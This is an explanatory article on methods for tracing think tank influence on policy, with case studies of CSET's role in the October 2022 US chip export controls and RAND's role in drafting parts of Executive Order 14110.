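# Think tank influence on specific AI policies: case studies

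## How influence on a policy is traced and credited

Think tanks are organisations outside government that produce research and proposals meant to inform policy. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers general policy institutes such as the RAND Corporation, university centres, and advocacy groups that do their own research. Since 2022, the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom have made a series of decisions on AI, including American limits on chip exports, reporting duties for companies that train the largest models, and a British state body to test such models. People have named a think tank as the source of many of these decisions. Some of these claims come from the think tank or its funder, and others come from opponents who want the policy to look like the work of a small, well-funded group.

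It is hard to establish how much credit a think tank deserves for a policy, in AI as in other fields. If six organisations publish papers in the same year recommending that companies report their largest training runs, and the government then requires it, all six can claim credit. The officials who wrote the rule seldom record whose paper they used, and they may have had the idea themselves. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008), a review of methods for studying lobbying, describes three further difficulties. Groups work through several channels, including direct contact with officials, public campaigns and a say in who gets appointed. A group that appears to have gained nothing may have prevented something worse. And a group that shaped a proposal early has no need to lobby later, so a researcher who looks only at the final vote will miss its influence.

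The people best placed to know a think tank's influence also have reasons to slant their answers. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson writes that think tank directors have two stock replies about their impact. They tell scholars that it is close to impossible to measure, but tell donors that it is enormous and offer counts of press citations, downloads and appearances before committees. Abelson objects that these are outputs, which reveal little about what policymakers decided. The Center for Global Development's *Measuring Think Tank Performance* (2013) also describes influence as inherently difficult to measure, and offers an index of public profile instead. In a passage that the website On Think Tanks reproduces, the economist Murray Weidenbaum wrote that every think tank overstates its influence, most of all to its funders.

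Dür notes that a group may also play down its influence to avoid provoking a counter-lobby, while its rivals may exaggerate it to provoke a public backlash. Officials tend to insist that nobody outside government swayed them. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists complain about each other's influence.

### Counterfactual influence and claimed credit

Counterfactual influence is the difference an organisation made compared with what would have happened without it. The organisation may have affected whether a policy happened at all. It may have affected the timing, if the government would otherwise have acted a year later, or after an election that would have changed its priorities. Or it may have affected the content, for instance by supplying the numerical threshold at which a legal duty applies, in a law that would have passed anyway.

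People who agree on the facts can still disagree about influence if they have different forms of it in mind. Dür recounts a study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. No fund was created, and the decisions moved to the international level, as the forum wanted. The study nevertheless concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Neither judgment quite answers the counterfactual question of whether the fund would have been created without the forum's opposition.

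Claimed credit is influence that an organisation, its funder or its critics assert, whether or not the record supports it. Some of these claims are true, but those who make them have a stake in the matter. A post on On Think Tanks goes further and describes every claim of influence as a political act, a claim of power over others.

Sincere claims of influence can also be wrong. An essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review compares two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Both had years of work, heavy funding, media campaigns and efforts to win business support. Congress passed the health bill in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. According to the essay, the difference may have been mainly luck. An evaluator who had studied only the health campaign could easily have concluded that its tactics caused its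 success.

Some evaluators have therefore given up on measuring the net difference. Befani (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, argued that traditional counterfactual analysis cannot capture everything involved in a policy change, and that evaluators should instead test whether a clearly defined process took place. That is easier to establish, but it doesn't show whether the policy would have been the same without the think tank. Suppose documents prove that an official copied a paragraph from one think tank's paper, while three other organisations were offering nearly the same paragraph. The think tank certainly contributed, but its counterfactual influence may be close to nil.

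### Policy windows

Timing explains much of why officials take up one proposal and ignore a similar one. In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is the short period when the three come together, and most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the window opens.

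Kingdon called people "policy entrepreneurs" when they put time and energy into attaching a proposal to a problem while a policy window is open. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates "visible" entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from "hidden" ones, such as analysts and academics. Think tanks have staff of both kinds.

No think tank caused the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which pushed AI up the agenda of many governments. Kingdon's account therefore suggests, as a rough expectation, that an organisation with a paper ready in 2023 is more likely to have shaped what a policy said than to have brought the policy about. But the account is easy to misuse. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, warns that the flexibility that makes it popular is also its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. Almost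 any success fits the metaphor afterwards, and the metaphor doesn't identify which of several ready proposals officials used.

### Process tracing and its four tests

Finding out whether a think tank influenced a policy takes process tracing, a method for explaining a single event by testing each step of a proposed causal chain against documents, dates and testimony. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the tests into four kinds, according to whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting an explanation. For example, the explanation might be that a think tank's paper supplied a clause in a government rule.

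A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a claim. For example, a visitor log showing that the paper's author met an official at the department a month before the rule came out makes it a little more plausible that the paper influenced the rule. But the two may have discussed something else, and an empty log would prove little, since they could have spoken by phone.

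Passing a *hoop test* is necessary for an explanation to hold but not sufficient to confirm it. For a paper to have influenced a policy, it must have reached the officials before they settled the text. Rich (2009), in *Policy Influence*, describes a case that fails this test. In 1971 Paul Weyrich, who was working for a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the American supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, days after the Senate had voted on the issue. The analysis therefore cannot have swayed that vote. Had it arrived a week earlier, influence would have been possible, but the timing would have been no better evidence of it than for any other paper that arrived before the vote.

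A *smoking gun* is evidence that is sufficient but not necessary to establish influence. For example, a rule might reproduce an oddity of a think tank's paper, such as a misnumbered cross-reference or a strange definition that nobody else had used. Coincidence is a poor explanation for such a match. The lack of one weakens the claim of influence but doesn't refute it, because government lawyers rewrite what officials borrow.

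A *doubly decisive* test settles a claim whether the claim passes or fails. For example, a complete drafting file might show that the clause was absent on Monday and that an official pasted in the think tank's paragraph on Tuesday, with a note naming the source. If the file contained no competing version, it would confirm the think tank's claim and rule out the rival explanations. If it traced the clause to somebody else, it would rule out the think tank's claim. Evidence this good is rarely available in evaluations, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods.

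Several weaker tests can together be as conclusive as one decisive test. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a horse trainer dies of a blow to the head. Holmes can rule out one human suspect because only someone in the trainer's household could have drugged the stable boy's supper. He can rule out suicide because a man could not shatter his own skull in that way. That leaves the horse, and several "straws in the wind", or weak clues, point to it. Collier also warns against applying such labels rigidly. The surgical knife found with the body is a "smoking gun" if such a knife is exceptionally unusual, but only a straw if it is somewhat unusual. Similarly, wording shared by a paper and a regulation is stronger evidence of influence if that wording was rare.

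Collier's later addendum to the article acknowledges that rival explanations can be compatible. For example, an official may already have wanted a rule, and a think tank may have told her where to set its limit.

Process tracing can miss influence because lobbying often happens in private, and a researcher who finds no evidence for one step may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Dür concludes that the method is likely to underestimate influence, while the cruder approach of comparing what a group wanted with what it got is likely to overestimate it. Process tracing can also overestimate influence if its tests are too easy to pass. Dür's prominent example is a 1995 study by Maria Green Cowles, who argued that a group of industrialists, the European Round Table, helped get the Single European Act passed. As Dür summarises it, her case relied on the group's access to decision-makers,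 the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the coincidence in time. One could expect all three even if the governments had been moving towards the Act anyway.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how strong and weak tests differ. It requires a starting probability that the claim is true. For each piece of evidence, it also requires the chance of finding that evidence if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The inputs in this example are invented.

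A reader starts at 30% for real influence by a think tank on a rule. She then finds a text match: the paper and the rule recommend the same thing in similar terms. She reckons such a match 90% likely with influence and 60% likely without it, because the idea was in wide circulation. Her new probability is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

A likeness that might have looked impressive side by side on a slide has moved her from 30% to 39%. Next, a released file turns up a documented draft, in which the clause appears in the think tank's own words before any official version existed. She puts this at 50% likely with influence, since such files often never come out, and 5% likely without it:

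(0.391 × 0.50) / (0.391 × 0.50 + 0.609 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

How far each piece of evidence shifts her estimate depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.5 for the match and 10 for the draft. If she had looked for the match and found nothing, her estimate would have shifted more than it did when she found it, falling from 30% to about 10%, which makes the match a hoop test.

Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, works through a similar case of policy influence. Broad alignment between two documents raises the probability of influence from 50% to only 66%, while a large amount of identical text raises it to 91%. She is more cautious about shared drafts, because an institution can read a draft and take nothing from it. She estimates a 70% chance that an organisation would have shared confidential drafts with the institution if it had influence, and a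 15% chance if it had none. With those two figures in place of 50% and 5%, the reader above would finish at 75% instead of 87%. These figures are judgements, but writing them down lets a critic challenge a particular number.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If they are, even weak evidence accumulates. In Befani's calculation, six pieces that are each 60% likely with influence and 40% likely without it raise the probability of influence from 50% to 92%. But evidence is often linked. Three interviewees from the same working group may be giving one agreed account, and an exchange of drafts makes a text match more likely. Befani suggests treating linked items as a single observation. The 87% above also assumes independence, so a careful reader would lower it somewhat.

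### Ranking the evidence

Researchers will rarely have defensible likelihoods for a real AI policy, but they can still roughly rank kinds of evidence by how strongly each can confirm influence when it is found.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Released documents, such as emails and drafts | An official had a particular text and used it | Releases are partial, so a gap proves little |
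| Text matches | Borrowing, if the wording is long or peculiar | Common ideas produce likeness without borrowing, above all in a large consultation |
| Testimony by officials | Whose work they read, and why they chose it | Memory fails, and officials have friends and reputations to protect |
| Personnel records | A route by which ideas could travel | A former researcher's job title does not reveal which ideas she pushed |
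| Order of events | That a claimed influence was impossible | Publishing first is common and confirms almost nothing |
| Self-reports | Where to look for better evidence | The writer gains from being believed |

A text match is strong evidence only when the wording is distinctive. A merely similar recommendation ranks near the bottom, next to the order of events. Testimony is far stronger when an official names the paper, the meeting and the paragraph than when he speaks warmly of a think tank's "leadership", and stronger still when the admission embarrasses him. Befani gives the example of an official who says that an organisation he is on good terms with influenced his institution, and warns evaluators not to treat this as conclusive without asking why else he might have said it.

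She also describes a bias that no ranking removes. When an institution has dealt with several think tanks, an evaluator tends to investigate only the one being evaluated. Admirers and critics of a particular funder are both prone to this. They can compile a long and accurate list of that funder's links to a policy without checking whether a trade association or a rival institute had just as many links.

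### Five questions for each policy

For a single AI policy, the method comes down to five questions.

1. What did the organisation supply? It may have been a draft, a number, a trained person or only an argument, and a draft is much easier to trace than an argument.
2. Through whom did it reach the decision? The answer should be a named official, adviser or legislator with some power over the text.
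3. What survived in the final text? The parts of the proposal that officials dropped or weakened count here as much as the parts they kept.
4. Which rival explanation is strongest? Officials may have settled on the idea already, a company may have wanted it for commercial reasons, or another think tank may have supplied the same thing.
5. Who claims the credit, or assigns it, and what do they stand to gain? An organisation's report to its funders and an opponent's exposé may agree that it was decisive, and their agreement adds little if neither has looked into the rivals.

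## Researchers in government and the 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had been proposing controls on China's chip industry since 2020, and in 2021 several of them went to work in the White House. People who believe that think tanks write American AI policy often cite this case, and it is one of their better examples, but the best-known part of the rule, the near-ban on selling AI chips, goes well beyond what CSET's main author on the subject had recommended.

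### What the researchers proposed

The first proposal was *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), published in April 2020 in a Brookings Institution series produced with CSET. Khan and Flynn noted that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories (fabs) but could not make most of the machines used in them. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan controlled over 90% of the market for those machines. Khan and Flynn argued that if the three governments refused to license sales, China would find it nearly impossible to build advanced fabs or keep them running. It would have to keep importing its best chips, and the exporting countries could then refuse to supply chips for particular uses, such as weapons design or surveillance.

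Khan and Flynn gave top priority to photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. They wanted governments to stop licensing any that could make transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. They estimated that their controls would reduce China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, and from 3% to 0.2% once capacity was weighted by quality. But they thought democracies should keep selling chips themselves to China for peaceful commercial purposes, because a general cut-off would send Chinese customers to Chinese fabs.

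Nine months later, Khan (2021) developed this into a set of options in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, covering machines, materials, design software, chip designs, finished chips and cloud computing. He recommended a presumption of denial, meaning that licensing officers would refuse applications by default, because they typically approved applications when they judged each on its merits. Of the cut-off points he compared, 45 nanometres was the boldest, but 28 or 16 would stay effective for longer because China was further from making its own machines for those sizes.

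Khan argued that governments should apply the controls together with the other producing countries or not at all, because customers would otherwise switch to non-American suppliers. He also warned that broad controls on finished chips could severely and irreparably harm the American industry. For AI chips, he suggested milder rules. Sellers would first report who was buying the chips and how many, and governments would then act against buyers who used them for military purposes or developed AI unsafely.

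In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018, published its final report. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and that it reach an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse licences for advanced lithography machines. This closely resembles the first of Khan's options, but it isn't independent support for CSET's position, because Jason Matheny, CSET's founder and first director, was one of the commissioners.

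### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Khan joined the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, in April 2021. Tarun Chhabra, the council's senior official for technology, had been a senior fellow at CSET and an editor of the Brookings series that included Khan and Flynn's paper. Matheny also recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's research project on cybersecurity and AI.

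Buchanan entered government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and state governments for a limited time. The borrowed employee usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the agency may reimburse some or all of the cost. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call this "governing by assignment" and describe it as a response to a severe shortage of experts in the federal government, especially in science and technology.

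These appointments gave CSET's ideas a route into government. Most of what outsiders know about how officials used those ideas comes from interviews. Alan Estevez took charge of BIS in the spring of 2022, as an under secretary of commerce. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a journalistic account of the policy, he recalls that White House officials began contacting him soon after he arrived, and that he had breakfast with Chhabra and Matheny. Several former officials quoted in the same account say that Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill were central to making the chip strategy happen.

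Estevez's account is fairly good evidence, since he headed the agency that issued the rule and has no obvious reason to share the credit with White House staff. But he also says that although he and Chhabra argued all the time, "moving in the same direction was not the issue". If the Commerce Department already wanted tighter controls, the former researchers did not have to persuade it to act, though they could have affected how far and how fast it moved.

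Other accounts of who was behind the controls are weaker. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the controls, and the news site Semafor described Buchanan in nearly the same words. ChinaTalk's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* attributes the rule to a small team, probably in the White House, with powerful protectors, but its writer admits to having no inside knowledge. *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (ArentFox Schiff, 2022) reports that the regulatory staff who write BIS's rules had been very hard to reach for two weeks beforehand. Career officials therefore probably drafted the text, regardless of who devised the policy.

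BIS did not publish a draft of the rule for comment before it took effect, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions. Researchers therefore cannot check public comments on a draft, as they normally would. Anyone who shaped the rule before October 2022 did so from inside the government or in private conversation with officials, which made the government posts held by CSET alumni more valuable.

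### How the chip test works

The rule's full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), requires a licence for any chip sent to China that meets two conditions at once:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800

interconnect = total rate of data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

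Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip processes. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying its speed by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. If the products differ, the highest one counts. BIS gives the examples of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, both of which meet the threshold exactly.

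Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second.

312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above 4,800; 600 meets the second condition

The A100 therefore needed a licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second.

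312 × 16 = 4,992, still above 4,800; but 400 is below 600

Nvidia could sell the A800 freely. Gregory Allen explains in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that with the second condition, on interconnect speed, officials were trying to restrict chips for training large models but not chips for games consoles. Companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a console needs one fast chip that works alone. But even with its data rate cut by a third, the A800 was still a very capable training chip. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition, one of several changes that CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes as closing loopholes. Rhodium Group's *All In* judges the 2023 package more ambitious than the original.

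Officials seem to have set the rule's thresholds so that they would just cover an existing chip, Nvidia's A100. Its data rate is exactly 600, and its processing score is only 4% over the threshold. In late August 2022, the Commerce Department had sent letters to Nvidia and AMD restricting sales of their best AI chips to China. Nvidia told investors that the restriction would also cover future chips roughly equal to the A100 in both processing and data exchange. Khan had identified AI chips by type, such as graphics processors built for servers, and had not proposed a formula of this kind.

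### Equipment, foreign products and US persons

The equipment controls apply to machines and to places. BIS put certain advanced chipmaking machines on its control list for China. It also required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab that makes any of the following:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors
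- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or below

A further clause covers parts and components that China could use to build chipmaking machines of its own.

Two legal devices extend the rule beyond American exporters. One, the foreign direct product rule, applies American law to a chip made abroad if the maker used American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced fab depends on American machines, so a Taiwanese fab needs a licence from Washington to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. BIS also used this device to restrict supplies to 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres and the surveillance firms Dahua and Megvii.

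The other device requires a "US person", which includes citizens and green card holders, to have a licence to ship, help to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the equipment has no American content. Congress had allowed such restrictions only for activities connected with weapons of mass destruction and a few other dangers, and they had normally applied when the person knew of the connection. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian industry to the armed forces, makes it harder to tell which items are made for restricted uses. It therefore required a licence for work on advanced fabs even when the person cannot determine the precise end use. Ambrose reported that firms had to suspend some activities in China immediately.

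### What matched the proposals and what was new

| Subject | CSET papers, 2020–21 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse licences; 45, 28 or 16 nm as possible limits | Presumption of denial; 16/14 nm for logic chips, with separate limits for memory |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt existing ones, on conditions | Case-by-case review for owners from the US and listed partner countries |
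| Finished AI chips | Report sales; deny them to the military and other dangerous users | Licence for every buyer in China, with a presumption of denial |
| Foreign direct product rule | Powerful, but to be used narrowly | Used for advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 named organisations |
| Technicians and repairs | Restrict technical data | Restrict the US persons who do the work |
| Allies | Act jointly or not at all | United States acts alone, after consultation |

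The equipment controls match Khan's work most closely. He had discussed a 16-nanometre limit, a presumption of denial and special treatment for foreign-owned fabs, and all three are in the rule. He had also made a minor recommendation to be lenient with foreign nationals who work with controlled technology inside American companies, and BIS exempted such employees from the new China licence requirements for chips and equipment. These four matches are not strong evidence of his influence, because most of them have another explanation. At about 16 nanometres, manufacturers switched to a new shape of transistor that needs different tools, so any engineer might have suggested that limit. American officials had also used presumptions of denial for years.

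The October rule's overall design also matches Khan and Flynn's 2020 argument that exporters gain leverage over chips only if they first control the machines that make them. When Nvidia disclosed the August letters, critics objected that banning American AI chips would only hand the Chinese market to Chinese designers. Allen replied with the same reasoning as Khan and Flynn, saying that a ban alone would have had that effect, but that the October rule also stopped China from manufacturing substitutes.

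But Khan had wanted to use that leverage against a few buyers in China, and in 2022 the government used it against all of them. His concern about the American industry's revenue may have mattered less by then, since the new threshold covered only a small part of the chip market. He may also have changed his mind after he entered government and saw classified material, or his superiors may have overruled him. No public document shows which explanation is right, but the record does show that officials didn't simply turn a CSET paper into law.

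Khan had made the whole scheme conditional on joint action, so the US decision to act alone is an even clearer departure from it. Much of the October rule did not apply to Dutch and Japanese machines, and both governments agreed to their own restrictions only in 2023.

### Other explanations for the rule

Several of the rule's main elements are older than CSET's proposals. In 2019, after pressure from the Trump administration, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes, to China. Khan and Flynn praised that decision as a "commendable start" to the approach they were suggesting, so officials cannot have first got the idea of denying China the best machines from their paper.

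The foreign direct product rule has a similar history. According to Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, the Trump administration used export controls to try to cut off the telecoms company Huawei's supply of semiconductors. In 2020 it extended them to chips that foreign fabs made for Huawei with American equipment. Khan cited the compliance of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as proof that the method worked. In December 2020 the administration put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports require special licences. Licence applications for equipment specific to chips of 10 nanometres and below faced a presumption of denial. The 2022 rule raised that limit to 16 nanometres and applied it to every fab in China.

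Concern about Chinese military computing explains the chip ban better than anything CSET had published by early 2021. In explaining the rule, BIS cites supercomputers that China uses for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and Entity List decisions from 2015, 2019 and 2021. The 2015 decision was meant to stop China's National University of Defense Technology from buying high-end Intel processors. Allen writes that the university got them anyway through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers. Officials who had watched that happen had good reason to doubt Khan's plan to sell chips to civilian buyers but not military ones.

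CSET later contributed to this argument. In June 2022 its researchers published *Silicon Twist*, a study of Chinese military purchasing records, and reported that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips they could identify in them. This was useful evidence for a ban covering all buyers, published four months before the rule. But officials had their own intelligence on the subject, and there is no public account of them relying on the study.

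Sullivan's speech of 16 September 2022 cannot have prompted the chip restrictions, because the letters to Nvidia and AMD had gone out three weeks earlier. It is better read as a public explanation of a decision already taken. Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that for advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This was a more aggressive goal than the two-generation lead that Matheny and his fellow commissioners had recommended. Steinfeld (2025) treats the controls as carrying out an aim in the speech, to impose costs on adversaries. Crediting Sullivan need not mean denying credit to the former CSET staff, since Chhabra and Khan worked for him.

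Other think tanks were debating the same question. In April 2020, the month of Khan and Flynn's paper, the Center for a New American Security published *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), which urged leading democracies to rethink their exports of advanced technology and used semiconductors as its example. Layton's *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020) already sorted the debate over equipment exports into three camps, ranging from no restrictions to full decoupling. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. Officials could therefore have cited several papers in favor of tighter controls, or the CSIS paper against them.

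The evidence suggests that some tightening of equipment controls was likely under Biden even without CSET, because the previous administration had begun it and Commerce was willing to continue. The former researchers probably had more effect on how much the government did at once than on whether it acted. A single rule covered chips, machines, components and people. Planning it required officials with detailed knowledge of the supply chain, and the government had few of them. A newly released draft or memo could overturn this judgement.

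### The documents released in 2026

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which reported on government records the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the records, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Buchanan and assigned him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

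These records are strong evidence that CSET's people got into the White House, which nobody disputes, but they don't fully support the headline. The newspaper quotes no draft of the chip rule, and no email or memo in which Buchanan or Matheny discusses it. Its account of Buchanan's part in the controls relies on Semafor's description of him.

Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. His reply leaves open whether he brought CSET's ideas with him, which would have been neither improper nor surprising for someone hired for his expertise.

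Critics allege a conflict of interest involving CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that staff borrowed from outside organisations were shaping policy for those organisations' funders. Chhabra has since gone to work for Anthropic.

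Khan and Flynn published their proposal in April 2020, before Anthropic existed, so they cannot have written it to suit the company. Because of the reimbursements, taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for Buchanan's time in government. By contrast, Grassley (2023), in a letter to the White House science office, asked about borrowed staff whose salaries came from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit with ties to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

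The Washington Examiner concedes that ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often back people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy probably influenced the chip controls by backing such people. Its grants paid for a group of specialists on chips and AI, including Khan, who might otherwise have worked on something else in 2020. The government had few such specialists at the time, and a new administration hired some of the group in 2021.

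The newspaper also reports that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", but this confuses two rules. In May 2025 the administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had issued that January to limit sales of AI chips to most of the world. It did not rescind the October 2022 controls, which BIS had tightened in 2023 and 2024. When it later let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, it did so by granting licences under those controls.

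## Outside drafting and Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks on AI and required companies to report on the training of their most powerful models. Less than seven weeks later, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had supplied drafts for parts of it. RAND is a large non-profit that runs four research centres for the federal government. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, has been its chief executive since 2022, when he left the White House. Unlike the researchers who worked on the chip controls, who had first become officials, RAND's staff worked on the order from outside government.

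An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only if an existing law gives the president power over them. White House staff usually write the first draft, and they often ask outside specialists for ideas or wording. The agencies then comment, and the White House budget office and the Justice Department check the text before the president signs. The public has no chance to comment. An expert who gives an official two usable paragraphs early may have a lot of influence, because later reviewers mostly amend the text they receive.

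### What Politico reported and what RAND conceded

Brendan Bordelon's Politico article drew on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on an unnamed AI researcher. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised its findings in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before the order was signed that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Jeff Alstott, RAND's senior information scientist, and some of his colleagues had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security.

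According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said this work provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND shares its research with policymakers. DailyAI also claims that RAND helped draft the "final documents". That is probably an exaggeration, since Cruz would surely have repeated the claim if Politico had reported it.

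The unnamed researcher, quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, complained that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions when it should have been helping the administration with its own priorities. In the researcher's view, that made RAND an "influence operation" and no longer a "technical assistance operation". Hiday and the researcher seem to agree that RAND made early recommendations but disagree about whether it should have.

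Hiday's concession is better evidence than Matheny's remark, because a spokesperson answering a hostile article has reason to play down the work. Neither Cruz nor DailyAI quotes the drafts or names the official who received them.

### The reporting duty and its legal basis

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government about:

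- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirements covered clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

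The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The order therefore presents the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, treating AI like a strategic material whose supply must be secured. The Act lets the government demand information from industry, and Commerce had long used it to survey manufacturers, but critics objected that Congress had never meant it for supervising commercial software.

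A power to demand information lets the government make a company disclose its safety tests, but it is a weak basis for making the company pass them or delay a release. The White House may therefore have left out some of RAND's ideas because it lacked the authority to adopt them.

### Alstott's six recommendations and section 4

Cruz added to Politico's findings his own claim that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official, Alstott (2023), made them in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

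| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 contains | Where the idea was already in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Reports on clusters, at a higher threshold; no security standard; identity checks planned only for foreign cloud customers | Proposals to track chips; a 2021 order on foreign cloud customers |
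| Developers must protect powerful models from theft, perhaps those above 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations must report their protections | Matheny's earlier testimony; company commitments of July 2023 |
| Independent assessors review models before training, during it and before release, and can hold unsafe ones back | Developers report their own red-team results; nobody has to approve a release | Senate proposals for licensing and for trial periods |
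| A safe harbour in which companies and agencies share safety problems | None; an advisory board on critical infrastructure comes closest | Information sharing in the July 2023 commitments |
| Providers of gene synthesis, and makers of the machines, must know their customers | A framework to encourage screening of customers, with compliance a condition of federal research funding | Existing government guidance |
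| Synthetic genetic material above a threshold, such as 50 base pairs, must go through screening for pathogens | The same framework covers sequences, but sets no length | Existing government guidance |

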